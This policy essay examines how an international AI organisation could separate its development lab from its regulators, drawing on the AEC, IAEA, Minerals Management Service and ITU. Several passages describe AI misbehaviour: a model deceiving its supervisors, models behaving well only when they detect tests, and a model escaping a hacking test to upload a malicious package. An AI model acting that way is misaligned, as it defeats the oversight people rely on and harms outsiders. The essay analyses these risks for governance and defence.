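The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is a well-documented example. Lilienthal, who had led the consultants, was its first chairman. A 1954 law allowed companies to build nuclear power stations and told the AEC both to encourage them and to regulate their safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over the regulation. According to the NRC's *History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements so heavy that they would hold back the industry. Another official NRC history calls the AEC's position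 a "statutory conflict of interest".

The conflict became serious when orders for reactors soared in the mid-1960s. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent, while their licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 per cent, according to a short NRC history of the period. The new reactors were also much larger. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that the building around a reactor might not hold if the fuel melted, so public safety now depended on the emergency cooling system. The AEC was planning an experimental reactor in Idaho to test such systems. But despite complaints from its own regulatory staff, it moved money from that project and other safety research to the breeder reactor, a design that makes more fuel than it uses.

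In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a simulated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break that had drained the original cooling water. The result surprised the researchers and cast doubt on the methods they used to predict accidents, although the model was too small and too unlike a real reactor to prove that the cooling systems would fail.

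The AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even withheld information from the congressional committee that oversaw it. The news would have come at a bad time for the agency, because power companies wanted faster licences, critics were opposing several new plants, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor.

The AEC already had a separate regulatory staff under its own director, Harold Price. The staff saw the danger and wanted more research on it, but they answered to a commission that also ran the breeder programme and decided where the research money went.

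*Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the breakup to a law that President Ford signed on 11 October 1974. In January 1975 the NRC took over regulation, and a new energy research agency took over development. The research agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

Separation did not immediately make the regulators effective. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the NRC states that its handling of the crisis led to a major review of its practices. President Carter's commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulators, many of whom had come from the AEC.

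Later critics complained that the NRC was too strict. Congress had taken the job of promoting nuclear energy away from its regulators in 1974, but gave a little of it back in 2024. A law that year told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. In 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, finds that the current reforms have made the NRC more efficient, but warns that badly targeted changes could damage its independence and the public's confidence in it.

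### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency still has a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote an activity and to regulate it. One department provides technical help and another carries out inspections, but both answer to the same director general and Board of Governors.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's two jobs, promoting nuclear power and policing it, conflicted in Syria. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building there that the American government later identified as a secret reactor. In November 2008, while the agency's inspectors were still investigating, its board approved a project to help Syria choose a site for a nuclear power station. The United States and some of its allies had objected. Mohamed ElBaradei, the director general, replied that Syria was entitled to help until someone proved the accusation. In 2011 the agency concluded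 that the building was very likely a reactor, and the board reported Syria to the Security Council.

ElBaradei's position was fair to Syria, but a body with no duty to promote nuclear power would not have had to take it. There were other awkward cases. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office calculated that the agency had given about $55 million in technical help over eleven years to Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, all of which were then on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism.

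The agency's worst failure, missing Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, had a different cause. Its inspectors mainly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and had little practical authority to look elsewhere. States responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it, but they did not divide the agency. Many developing countries see technical help as part of what they get in return for accepting inspections, and a separate inspectorate would have less to offer them.

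The agency is also a weaker cautionary example than the AEC. It owns no power stations and is funded mainly by its members' contributions, so it does not lose income when it finds a violation. The Lab would face much more financial pressure.

### The US Minerals Management Service

James Watt, the American interior secretary, created the Minerals Management Service in 1982 to collect royalties from companies that extracted oil and gas on federal property, lease areas of seabed for drilling, and regulate the safety of the drilling. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped.

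Government investigators had already reported in 2008 that some of the agency's employees accepted meals, trips and other gifts from oil companies. Many people now concluded that the agency had been lenient about drilling because it needed the revenue. A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break it up. A revenue office opened in October 2010, and separate bureaus for leasing and safety followed a year later. All three stayed in the Interior Department.

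In the Harvard dissertation *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2012) doubts that collecting revenue made the agency a lax regulator. The revenue division had a large base in Colorado, far from the Gulf, and used its own computer systems. The offshore division often failed to pass on the production figures that the revenue auditors needed, which would be unlikely if its staff were bending the rules to raise revenue. The two divisions also competed for money. Until 1997, each extra dollar for the revenue division was associated with about two dollars less for the offshore division.

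From 1997, Congress let the offshore division keep some rental income. This income came only from leases that were not yet producing oil, and Congress set the amount in advance, so the division gained nothing by approving wells quickly, though critics saw the income as a reason for it to please the oil companies.

Carrigan is less reassuring about the other combination, leasing and safety within the offshore division. Watt had good reason to combine them, because the two older agencies that had shared the work duplicated some tasks and overlooked others. But presidents, Congress and the public came to want more drilling, and a division that did both jobs could respond by favouring development over safety. This part of the history is the most relevant to AI, because the members of Guerreschi's organisation would want the Lab to succeed.

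The breakup has a mixed record. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that the new safety bureau's own restructuring had not addressed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. The bureau tightened its well-control rules that year, then relaxed some of them in 2019 under a president who wanted more drilling.

### What research on American agencies has found

These cases are all famous because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often a dual mandate does harm. Carrigan looked for a general pattern in scores that the White House budget office gave to more than a thousand federal programmes between 2002 and 2008. For each of 144 agencies, he averaged the part of the scores that rated, from 0 to 100, how well programmes were meeting their goals. He also used a survey that asked federal employees whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals.

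| Work of the agency | Number of agencies | Average score | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to its goals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Only regulation | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The mixed agencies scored nine points lower than the other 106 taken together. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. The gap grew to about 9.5 points when Carrigan allowed for agencies' funding and for either their political leanings or their parent departments.

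Carrigan found that regulatory programmes in mixed agencies did about as badly as the agencies' other programmes, averaging 49.0 and 48.2 respectively. Critics of dual mandates usually expect regulation to suffer while the other work does well. Most other mixtures did no measurable harm. For example, agencies that combined research and development with other programmes performed about as well as those that did not. This is mildly encouraging for a regulator that wants to do its own research, although Carrigan did not test the pairing of regulation with research.

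Bush administration officials awarded the scores and seem to have favoured conservative agencies. An agency with the politics of the Department of the Interior scored about 11 points more than one with those of the Department of Labor, a bigger gap than the one for mixed work. Only eleven agencies did nothing but regulate. The scores also measure whether agencies met official goals, not whether they prevented disasters. The most important weakness is that Carrigan compared different agencies rather than the same ones before and after a split, so his figures do not show that dividing a mixed agency would improve it.

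Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, finds that agencies with more programmes did worse largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies, which left their staff less certain about the agency's priorities. He cautions that the usual remedies can also do harm. If managers rank the goals, staff may neglect the lower ones, and if managers separate the units, the units may fail to coordinate. The missing production figures at the Minerals Management Service are an example of such a coordination failure.

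Biber (2009) argues in *Too Many Things to Do* that an agency with several goals will tend to neglect one that is hard to measure if it interferes with one that is easy to measure. His main case is the US Forest Service, which has to produce timber and also protect forests. The service long favoured timber, which is easier to measure than the health of a forest. Because Biber relies on economic models and case studies, he can explain why agencies neglect such goals but not how often they do.

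Biber thinks that splitting agencies helps only when their tasks are separable. He argues that it would be silly to have separate agencies for logging, mining and grazing on the same land, because they would need a coordinator, which would then have to balance the conflicting goals itself. He also examines ways for one agency to check another. The weakest is a right to comment. The Endangered Species Act provides a stronger one by requiring other federal agencies to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service to make sure that their projects do not drive a species to extinction. Citizens can sue agencies that ignore this duty, which gives the law force but leads to a lot of litigation.

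### The Lab's conflict of interest

Guerreschi's organisation would have to support the Lab and restrain it at the same time, the combination that Carrigan found most harmful. If Biber is right, safety would suffer. It is easy to see how much the Lab earns and whether its latest model beats its rivals', but very hard to measure how much a precaution has reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative gives the Lab and the AI Safety Agency different tasks, but both would belong to one organisation and ultimately answer to the same member states. Those states would also run the Lab, order its products in advance and share its profits with their citizens. The Lab would have to stay at or near the front of the field to cover its costs.

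Suppose the AI Safety Agency found, a month before release, that the Lab's new model could deceive the people supervising it. Stopping the release would cost the member states income, give rival companies time to pull ahead, and perhaps leave the Lab unable to repay its lenders. The members could overrule the agency, or wait and appoint a more accommodating director. The AEC's commissioners concealed bad news even though they were under less pressure, with no investors to repay.

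The Lab's planned income includes fees for "compliance certifications", but the Initiative does not specify what these would cover. If the Lab certified its own systems, outsiders would have little reason to trust the certificates. If it certified other companies' systems, it would be inspecting its competitors, and could delay a rival's model or learn from it. Private developers would then have good reason to expect stricter treatment than the Lab, and would be less willing to let inspectors in. The organisation could avoid this by moving all certification out of the Lab. Preferably, it would fund certification from members' contributions, because a certifier that depends on fees has a reason to please whoever pays them.

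The Initiative is also willing to merge the Lab with the superpowers' projects into one global laboratory. This would end the race between them, but the AI Safety Agency would then regulate one dominant developer, owned by the same states the agency answers to. The agency would also have fewer independent models to compare with the Lab's and fewer outside experts to consult.

The consultants' reasoning supports this design less than the campaign assumes. In 1946 the main danger was a government that wanted bombs. An international owner was safer because it did not want them, so the Authority could concentrate on finding illegal national plants. But an international owner could still lose control of an AI system, as MIRI objects. In this respect, advanced AI is more like the AEC's power reactors, which could melt down no matter who owned them.

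The argument about rivalry does not apply either, because the Lab would compete with other developers instead of replacing them. Recruitment also looks easier than the consultants feared. Britain's AI Safety Institute builds no leading models, yet it has hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Their point about knowledge still applies. Inspectors who have never trained a large model may not recognise a method that makes dangerous systems much cheaper to build, or notice that a developer has trained a model to behave well only during tests. They need practical experience, with their own computers and access to companies' models. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed would give researchers this experience without making them compete for customers, although they could still fall behind if companies kept their newest methods secret.

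### Three remedies

States could found the Lab and the AI Safety Agency as separate organisations, each with its own treaty, staff and budget, as Guerreschi preferred in 2023. The Agency's head could then stop the Lab's work without defying a shared employer.

A second treaty would not be enough to separate the two bodies if the same states controlled both and still depended on the Lab's profits. The three successors to the Minerals Management Service all answered to one interior secretary, and the NRC has had to respond to presidents and Congresses that wanted more nuclear power. States could make the separation real by giving countries outside the Lab a large share of the votes in the safety body and funding it through fixed contributions. The safety body would also need a guaranteed right to examine the Lab's models and records, because its staff would no longer hear about them from colleagues.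 The two bodies would need less coordination than Biber's logging and grazing agencies, since inspectors and engineers do not have to agree on a joint plan.

The cheaper remedy is to keep one organisation but give its units independent heads and budgets. Inspectors would stay close to the engineers and could learn from them, as the consultants wanted. The AEC's regulators had their own director and the arrangement still failed, so the AI Safety Agency would need money that the governing body could not move to the Lab, a director whom it could not easily dismiss, and the right to publish its findings without permission. If the agency ordered the Lab to stop a project, only a large majority of member states, voting in public, should be able to reverse the order.

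American bank regulation has a similar arrangement. After the 2008 financial crisis, as Carrigan describes, Congress moved consumer protection work from several regulators into a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It put the bureau inside the Federal Reserve but gave it a single task and a head appointed by the president. The Federal Reserve funds the bureau, up to a legal limit, so the bureau does not have to ask Congress for a budget each year.

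These protections proved fragile. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the bureau's head at will. In 2025 an acting head appointed by President Trump told staff to stop most of their work, and Congress cut the bureau's funding cap by nearly half. A treaty is harder to change than an American law, so an AI charter could make such protections last longer. But member states would still choose the agency's leaders, and could choose weak ones.

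Leaving out the laboratory, as MIRI's plan for a halt does, would remove the conflict of interest, because the organisation would own nothing that competed with the companies it regulated. But it could no longer offer states its main reward for joining, a share in leading AI, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's experience suggests that small states value such rewards. A research centre could supply much of the technical knowledge, and states could require companies to offer members access to their models as a condition of a licence.

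A regulator with no laboratory could still become too friendly with the industry. The Minerals Management Service drilled no wells, but inspectors in its Lake Charles, Louisiana, office accepted meals and hunting trips from the companies they inspected. One employee told investigators that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and had grown up in the same towns as the people on the platforms. AI inspectors would come from an even smaller group, since only a few companies train the most capable models. Many would hope to work for those companies again. Any of the three remedies would therefore need rules on gifts and changing jobs.

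If states insist on a laboratory, the safest choice is to have separate organisations build and police AI. The AEC's internal separation failed because the people at the top wanted the technology to succeed, and the Lab's owners would want that at least as much. If states mainly want safety, a regulator with its own research centre would keep most of what the consultants asked for and avoid the commercial conflict.

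States could also keep the power to relax the requirement of human control, which the campaign would leave to the organisation. According to Biber, Congress did something similar with the Wilderness Act of 1964. The Forest Service had been reopening protected land to logging as timber became more valuable, so Congress took away its power to create or abolish wilderness areas. Member states could likewise require every national legislature to approve any relaxation of human control. Approval would be slow, but the importance of the decision would justify the delay.

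## Drawing boundaries and settling disputes between the agencies

An AI organisation with several agencies has to decide where one agency's work ends and another's begins. The three-agency proposal describes each agency's purpose, but not what would happen if two agencies claimed the same task or if all three left a task to someone else.

### What goes wrong when agencies share the work

The US Government Accountability Office has often used packaged sandwiches to show the trouble an arbitrary boundary can cause. A factory that made ham sandwiches with one slice of bread came under the Department of Agriculture, which inspected it every day. If the sandwiches had two slices, the factory came under the Food and Drug Administration, which inspected it about once every five years. A factory that made both kinds had to satisfy both agencies.

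Making several agencies jointly responsible prevents such gaps on paper, but each agency may assume that another is dealing with a problem. A 2026 American executive order makes the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly responsible for setting up classified tests of AI models. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, wants Congress to specify clearly who leads and who is accountable.

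Agencies also keep information from each other, often for good reasons such as protecting a source. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had an American visa. The FBI did not start looking for him in the United States until late August 2001, and on 11 September he helped hijack one of the planes. An AI laboratory would also have a good reason to withhold information, because an account of how a model got past its controls could help other people defeat the same controls.

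A duty to share information is not enough. Oppenheimer (1947), in *Functions of the International Agency in Research and Development*, told the UN Atomic Energy Commission from experience that "it is very hard to give away a secret", because complicated knowledge took weeks of teaching. Inspectors who received all of the Lab's records would likewise need its engineers to explain them, and the engineers would have other work to do.

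Oppenheimer guessed that a flourishing atomic authority's development work might occupy a tenth of the world's physicists and chemists. Far fewer people know how to train a leading AI model, and all three AI agencies would want to hire them. The campaign has promised the Lab's staff market salaries. If the AI Safety Agency paid ordinary UN salaries, the Lab would get most of the people who could tell whether its models were dangerous.

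### Dividing by function or by stage

The three AI agencies are functional units, meaning that each does one kind of work wherever it is needed. The alternative is to make each unit responsible for everything that happens at one stage of production.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission planned its control agency largely by stage of production. On 10 April 1947, one of its committees agreed on a list of topics, the *Summary of principal subjects to be incorporated in specific proposals* (UN Atomic Energy Commission, 1947). Working papers followed on locating and mining ores (UN, 1947), processing and purifying them (UN, 1947), and making nuclear fuel and running reactors (UN, 1947). They described these as the duties of a single agency, but a charter could have divided the agency into departments by the same stages.

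This approach suited uranium, which passes through the stages in order and can be weighed at each one. If a mine sends out ten tonnes of ore and the refinery receives nine, somebody has to explain the difference. Each stage also needed its own rules. According to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's index to its reports, the proposals on mining covered quotas and compensation for mine owners, and those on nuclear fuel covered the risk of a government seizing it.

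The stages still depended on one another. Wei, el-Kourdajy and colleagues (1947) explained in *Processing & Purification of Source Materials* that the rules for refining followed from the decisions that the agency would own the material coming out of the mines and manage all the plants making nuclear fuel. A refining department could not have written its rules without knowing what the mining and fuel departments had decided.

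Responsibility for detecting secret activities was harder to divide. The proposals for mining, refining and fuel each had a section on detection, but a government building a bomb in secret would need all three stages. A mining inspector might find an unexplained road and a refinery inspector a missing shipment of acid, and neither would think much of it until someone connected the two. The commission's first report had therefore called for the agency to combine such information.

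Research and inspection did not fit the scheme, so the commission treated them as functions. A UN paper of 22 April 1947 covered research in seven pages. The UN's *Rights of and limitations on the international agency in relation to inspections* (July 1947) was 17 pages long, six more than the paper on refining. Inspectors needed the same rights everywhere, including on military bases, and governments wanted to know when the inspectors would need a warrant.

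The commission left the agency's organisation until later. In December 1947 Frederick Osborn, the deputy American representative, wrote that the main delegations were willing to start on "Organizational Structure", provided they found no serious disagreement. They had agreed to stop there for the time being because the later topics were too controversial. Five months later the commission declared an impasse. The index to its three reports lists only one page on the agency's organisational structure, and that page is part of the list of topics. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had also left the form of organisation to later talks, so after three years nobody had decided which part of the agency would do what.

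AI also has stages, which are making chips, building data centres, and training, testing, releasing and running a model. Chips resemble ore because inspectors can count them and follow them from the factory. But a trained model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy, so an inspector who sees one copy arrive at the next stage cannot rule out other copies. Developers also go back and forth between the stages, retraining a model after a bad test or using customers' conversations to improve the next version. A department responsible only for training would repeatedly lose track of the model and then get it back changed.

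Dividing the agencies by function therefore suits most of the work on AI, with a separate unit for tracking chips. The disadvantage is that several agencies will be working in the same data centre, on the same model, at the same time.

### Where the three agencies overlap

The most serious overlap concerns the control systems of frontier AI. The Lab would have to build these systems into its models and data centres. The AI Safety Agency would set the safety standards for them, while the IT Security Agency would, in the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's words, "develop and certify" them. The IT Security Agency would therefore be judging systems it had itself supplied to the Lab and, if one failed, its own certification of that system.

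The sponsors define control systems broadly. In the 2023 version, Guerreschi included attempts by testers to make a model misbehave, real-time monitoring and regular audits. These are also the main ways to find out whether a model is dangerous, which is the AI Safety Agency's job. If a model passed tests that the IT Security Agency had certified but the AI Safety Agency thought too easy, the Lab could fairly say that it had done what the organisation required.

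The campaign lists "AI value systems" among the uses of the IT Security Agency's secure hardware. Protecting a model's values from tampering is a security task, but choosing those values and training the model to follow them is alignment research, which belongs to the Lab. A charter that assigned "value systems" to the IT Security Agency without separating these tasks would make a dispute with the Lab likely.

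Under the 2023 version, the second and third bodies would also both have regulated private AI companies. The second would have enforced the ban on dangerous AI. The third, now the IT Security Agency, would have written rules for all providers of AI and social media, and certified the systems that scan users' conversations for serious crimes. If a chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent, the company might have received orders from both bodies. The second could have treated the model as dangerous, and the third could have treated the failure to flag the conversation as a breach of its rules. The 2024 description no longer gives the IT Security Agency this general power over providers, but still lists social media among the systems it would certify.

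Some tasks are not clearly assigned to any agency. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative wrote in April 2024 that the organisation might take exclusive control of one or a few of the most capable systems, which it called "root safe AGI", but it did not say which agency would hold them. The Lab would know how to run such a system, but giving it control would put the most powerful AI in the world under the people with the strongest commercial reason to use it. The experts who would review the Lab's unpublished models in private also belong to none of the three agencies, so it is unclear who would have to act on their findings.

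Oppenheimer's testimony suggests a way to reduce these overlaps. He gave the atomic agency "primary responsibility" for work it needed, such as developing reactors and understanding explosives. The agency had to ensure this work was done, partly in its own laboratories, but others could usually do it too. He used the word "monopoly" only for a few fields, chiefly atomic explosives and reactors that used large amounts of explosive material. An AI charter could likewise give one agency primary responsibility for each task while letting the others contribute. For instance, the Lab could study how to test models, but the AI Safety Agency would decide which tests counted.

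Oppenheimer also advised against putting two different kinds of work in one laboratory. Engineers with a deadline thought the scientists lazy, and the scientists found the engineers' practical concerns irritating, so the laboratory soon became "all one thing or all the other". The Lab is supposed to lead the field in both AI capability and safety research. If Oppenheimer was right, one would come to dominate, and the Lab's need for income suggests it would be capability.

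### Who decides which AI is too dangerous

In the 2023 version, Guerreschi wrote into the Lab's mandate that the chance of catastrophe must stay below one in a million over a hundred years. He gave the second body a ban to enforce, but only outside the Lab. On a literal reading, the Lab would have applied the risk limit to itself, and the body with the power to enforce a ban would have had no authority over the Lab.

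Nobody can measure a risk as small as one in a million over a century for a new kind of machine. That limit averages one in a hundred million a year. To show from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk is below it, an agency would need about 300 million years of operation without a catastrophe, or 300,000 years if it ran a thousand similar systems at once. Developers replace their models within months, and a single failure during the test would be the catastrophe the limit is meant to prevent.

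Engineers normally get round this problem by multiplying the chances that separate safeguards will fail. Suppose the Lab's tests miss one dangerous model in a hundred, the AI Safety Agency's audit misses one in a hundred, and the certified controls fail to contain one in a hundred. If the failures are independent, one dangerous model in a million gets past all three. But if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, it may pass the audit for the same reason that it passed the tests. If every model that gets past one safeguard gets past them all, the figure is one in a hundred, which is ten thousand times higher. Having three agencies makes independent failures more likely only if they use different methods and do not copy each other's results.

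American nuclear regulators had trouble estimating the risk of accidents even for reactors, which they knew well. A large government study in 1975 estimated the chance of a serious reactor accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Reviewers found that it had greatly understated the uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The accident at Three Mile Island followed in March. An AI model has no such parts with known failure rates, so an estimate made the same way would rest on even less data.

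Guerreschi's comparison with a supervolcano does not help either. An event with a one-in-a-million chance per century happens on average once every 100 million years, but at least two supervolcanic eruptions have occurred in the past 75,000 years, at Toba in Indonesia and Taupō in New Zealand. He may have meant the chance that such an eruption would wipe out humanity, which is much smaller and also unknown.

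His definition also leaves open whether the limit applies to each system or to all of them together. If the agency approved 10,000 systems with independent risks, each just under the limit, the chance that at least one caused a catastrophe would be about 1 per cent. The agency could apply the rule correctly every time and still allow far more risk than the public expected. Somebody would have to track the total risk, and none of the three mandates includes this.

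The campaign has not said which agency would write the adjustable definition that replaced the number in 2024. The definition depends on how much risk the world should accept, which is a political decision that the member states should make. Deciding whether a particular model exceeds the limit is a technical task that fits the AI Safety Agency. The Lab should supply evidence but not make that decision, since its income would depend on the result. The IT Security Agency should report only whether the controls work as designed.

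States could then keep the one-in-a-million figure as an aim and set the legal limit on something inspectors can observe. Oppenheimer gave similar advice about atomic explosives. He thought it pointless to forbid people to think about them, and wanted to prohibit only work that required significant quantities of nuclear fuel, because a competent agency would know where the fuel was. For AI, the observable limits could include the amount of computation used in training and success in specified tests, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network. These are imperfect signs of danger, and a training method that needs less computation could make the computation limit obsolete. But two agencies that disagreed about whether a model had crossed such a limit could settle the matter by checking the records, which they could not do with an estimate of what might happen over a century.

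### Three sectors in one telecommunications agency

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has three largely self-governing sectors. One manages radio frequencies and satellite orbits, one writes technical standards, and one helps poorer countries build networks. *Tomorrow's ITU*, the 1991 report of a committee set up by the member states, reviewed the union's structure. In December 1992 a conference in Geneva replaced the older technical committees with the three sectors. The member states elect the head of each sector, so the secretary-general cannot simply replace one who refuses to cooperate.

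This structure divides work partly by subject (radio) and partly by function (standards and development). A mobile phone network uses both radio links and cables, so it falls under two sectors. The radio sector handles the link between the phone and the mast, and the standards sector handles much of the network behind it.

When work concerns more than one sector, the sectors' advisory groups can name a lead sector, which asks the others for the requirements they consider essential and builds these into its draft. If the lead sector has difficulty meeting a requirement, it must consult the sector that asked for it. The lead sector gives the final approval. This procedure is close to Oppenheimer's idea of primary responsibility. It would suit writing standards for AI control systems, with the AI Safety Agency in the lead and the IT Security Agency stating the security requirements.

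The ITU's secretary-general chairs a committee that handles administrative and financial matters involving more than one of its three sectors. The other members are a deputy and the heads of the sectors. The committee tries to decide unanimously. If the chair lacks majority support and the matter is too urgent to wait for the ITU's governing council, the chair may decide alone but must promptly explain the decision to the council in writing.

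Official reviews suggest that these arrangements have kept the overlaps manageable but have not removed them. In 2014, more than twenty years after the reform, the member states passed a resolution on coordinating the three sectors and avoiding duplicated work. They have revised it twice since. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which examines how UN agencies are run, reviewed the ITU in 2016 and also saw a need for closer coordination.

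The ITU can tolerate this because its disputes are rarely urgent. If two groups of engineers write standards on the same subject, they waste money and confuse manufacturers, but nobody has to decide overnight whether to switch something off. Its sectors also don't police one another. The ITU's procedures are therefore a better guide to how AI agencies could share routine work than to how they should handle an emergency.

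### A model breaks out of a test

An emergency of this kind occurred in 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face. Suppose the Lab is testing the hacking ability of a new model that member states are waiting to use. The testers have told the model that it is in a simulation, but a configuration error has left it connected to the internet. It disregards signs that its surroundings are real and uploads a malicious package to a public software repository.

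The people who run the software repository might learn of it first, by finding the malicious package. They would not know where the package came from and would have no reason to call Geneva. Inside the organisation, the Lab's testers might notice the outside connection in their logs. The IT Security Agency might also notice it, if alerts from its certified monitoring systems went to its own staff. The AI Safety Agency, which has the mandate to act against dangerous AI, might learn of it last.

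Something similar happened after the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear power station detected the fallout two days later, before the Soviet government had announced the accident. Within five months, states had agreed on a convention that requires governments to immediately notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and affected countries of such accidents. The AI organisation would need an equivalent rule from the beginning, and the rule would have to cover the organisation's own Lab.

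The Lab's director could stop the test but would probably hesitate to stop all work on the model. Under the 2023 version, the second body could not have intervened, because its ban applied only outside the Lab. The 2024 version bans dangerous AI worldwide, but the AI Safety Agency would first have to decide that this model was dangerous. The Lab could argue that the model had done what its testers asked and that a network setting was at fault.

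The IT Security Agency might have a quicker way to stop the model. The 2023 text makes certified controls compulsory for the most advanced permitted systems, so the agency could make it illegal to run the model by withdrawing the certificate for the faulty network controls. This would halt the Lab's main project, even though the agency has no mandate to judge whether AI is safe. The agency would also be admitting that its certificate was wrong, which might make it reluctant to act.

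Companies might keep using the model after the test was stopped. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative promises companies that join the Lab permanent access to its core technology, so any that already had copies could cite their contracts and continue. Turning everything off immediately could also destroy evidence, because some of it may exist only in the memory of running machines.

The investigation would have to examine both the network and the model. The Lab, which trained the model, would prefer to blame the network; the IT Security Agency, which certified the network controls, would prefer to blame the model; and the AI Safety Agency, which set the standards for the test, would prefer to find that somebody had ignored them. These preferences could distort the result even if nobody lied, since each agency would naturally look hardest at the parts it understood best and was not responsible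 for.

American aviation keeps accident investigators separate from regulators, so the investigators have no earlier regulatory decisions of their own to defend. The National Transportation Safety Board began inside the Department of Transportation in 1967, and a 1974 law made it fully independent. The board lets manufacturers and airlines help establish the facts, but draws its own conclusions. It cannot order changes, but the department must reply to its recommendations within 90 days.

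The agencies might still disagree once the facts were known. The IT Security Agency might certify the repaired network, and the Lab might want to resume testing the next day. The AI Safety Agency might want the model retrained first, because a model that ignored signs of a real target once could do so again somewhere else. Both positions could be reasonable. The campaign promises checks and balances between the agencies but names nobody to settle such a dispute. If it went to the organisation's governing body, the states waiting for the model would help decide it.

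The rules that apply during a dispute may matter more than who decides it. The Lab would gain from every delay if it could keep working until a ruling, but the AI Safety Agency would have no reason to hurry if the pause stayed in force. The pause should stay in force because it costs money, whereas a second break-in could harm people outside the organisation who never agreed to the risk. The decision should have a deadline so that the agency can't prolong the pause by delaying.

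### What the charter would have to say

Seven clauses would settle most of this case. The time limits are only suggestions.

1. The AI Safety Agency has primary responsibility for deciding whether a system is too dangerous, including systems that belong to the Lab. It also takes any safety matter that the charter has not assigned, until the member states give it to someone else.
2. The IT Security Agency may not certify equipment that it designed or built. Its certificates show that a control works as specified, and do not show that a model is safe.
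3. The Lab and the IT Security Agency must report any unauthorised access to an outside system to the AI Safety Agency within 24 hours, preserve the evidence, and warn the owners of the system. The AI Safety Agency has its own staff in the Lab, with direct access to the logs.
4. Such an incident automatically suspends all use of the model, including by companies that hold copies, whatever their contracts allow. Each of the three agencies can also order a pause, but only the AI Safety Agency can end one.
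5. An investigator who belongs to none of the agencies reports publicly on the causes within 60 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Each agency must reply in writing.
6. If two agencies claim the same power, a standing panel decides within seven days which of them has it. The panel does not decide whether the model is safe.
7. The pause stays in force during any dispute, unless a large majority of member states votes in public to end it.

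The automatic suspension in the fourth clause relies on a "tripwire", a result that triggers a response agreed in advance. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposes an international body to ensure that states adopt tripwires, model registration and disclosure of information about models. A register would also help the people who found the malicious package, if it listed whom to call.

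Tripwires spare the agencies an argument in the first hours of an incident, but they need careful wording. A model being tested for hacking ability is supposed to break into machines set up as targets, so the clause has to distinguish those machines from all others. It should also allow for trivial cases, such as a model guessing the password to a colleague's printer. If minor incidents repeatedly stopped the Lab's work for weeks, its staff would have a strong incentive to play down serious ones.

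## Enforcing the rules and restraining the enforcer

Staff posted in the Lab could read its logs and halt a dangerous test. To police everyone else, an AI agency would have to find out which governments and companies were breaking the rules, even when they lied to it, and make them stop. An agency powerful enough to do that could also abuse its power.

### What inspectors can count

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes verification as one party's ability to attest to what another has done. In AI this might mean confirming the size of a training run, which safety tests a developer applied, or how the finished model is used. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) focuses on two violations, unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres, and lists ten ways to detect them. A state can use some of these alone, such as satellite surveillance.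 Others require the suspect to admit inspectors, or governments to agree on rules for advanced chips.

Chips are the easiest part to count. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 would give each state 120 days to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Owners could keep them, but only in buildings open to inspection. States would update their lists every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that nobody could report working chips as broken and move them to a secret site. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is realistic while one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI.

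Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 such chips is hard to hide, because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be difficult to find. The agreement forbids undeclared groups of chips far smaller than other countries could find on their own. It depends on sales records, whistleblowers and the local police to find them, but the police will be little help if their own government is hiding the chips.

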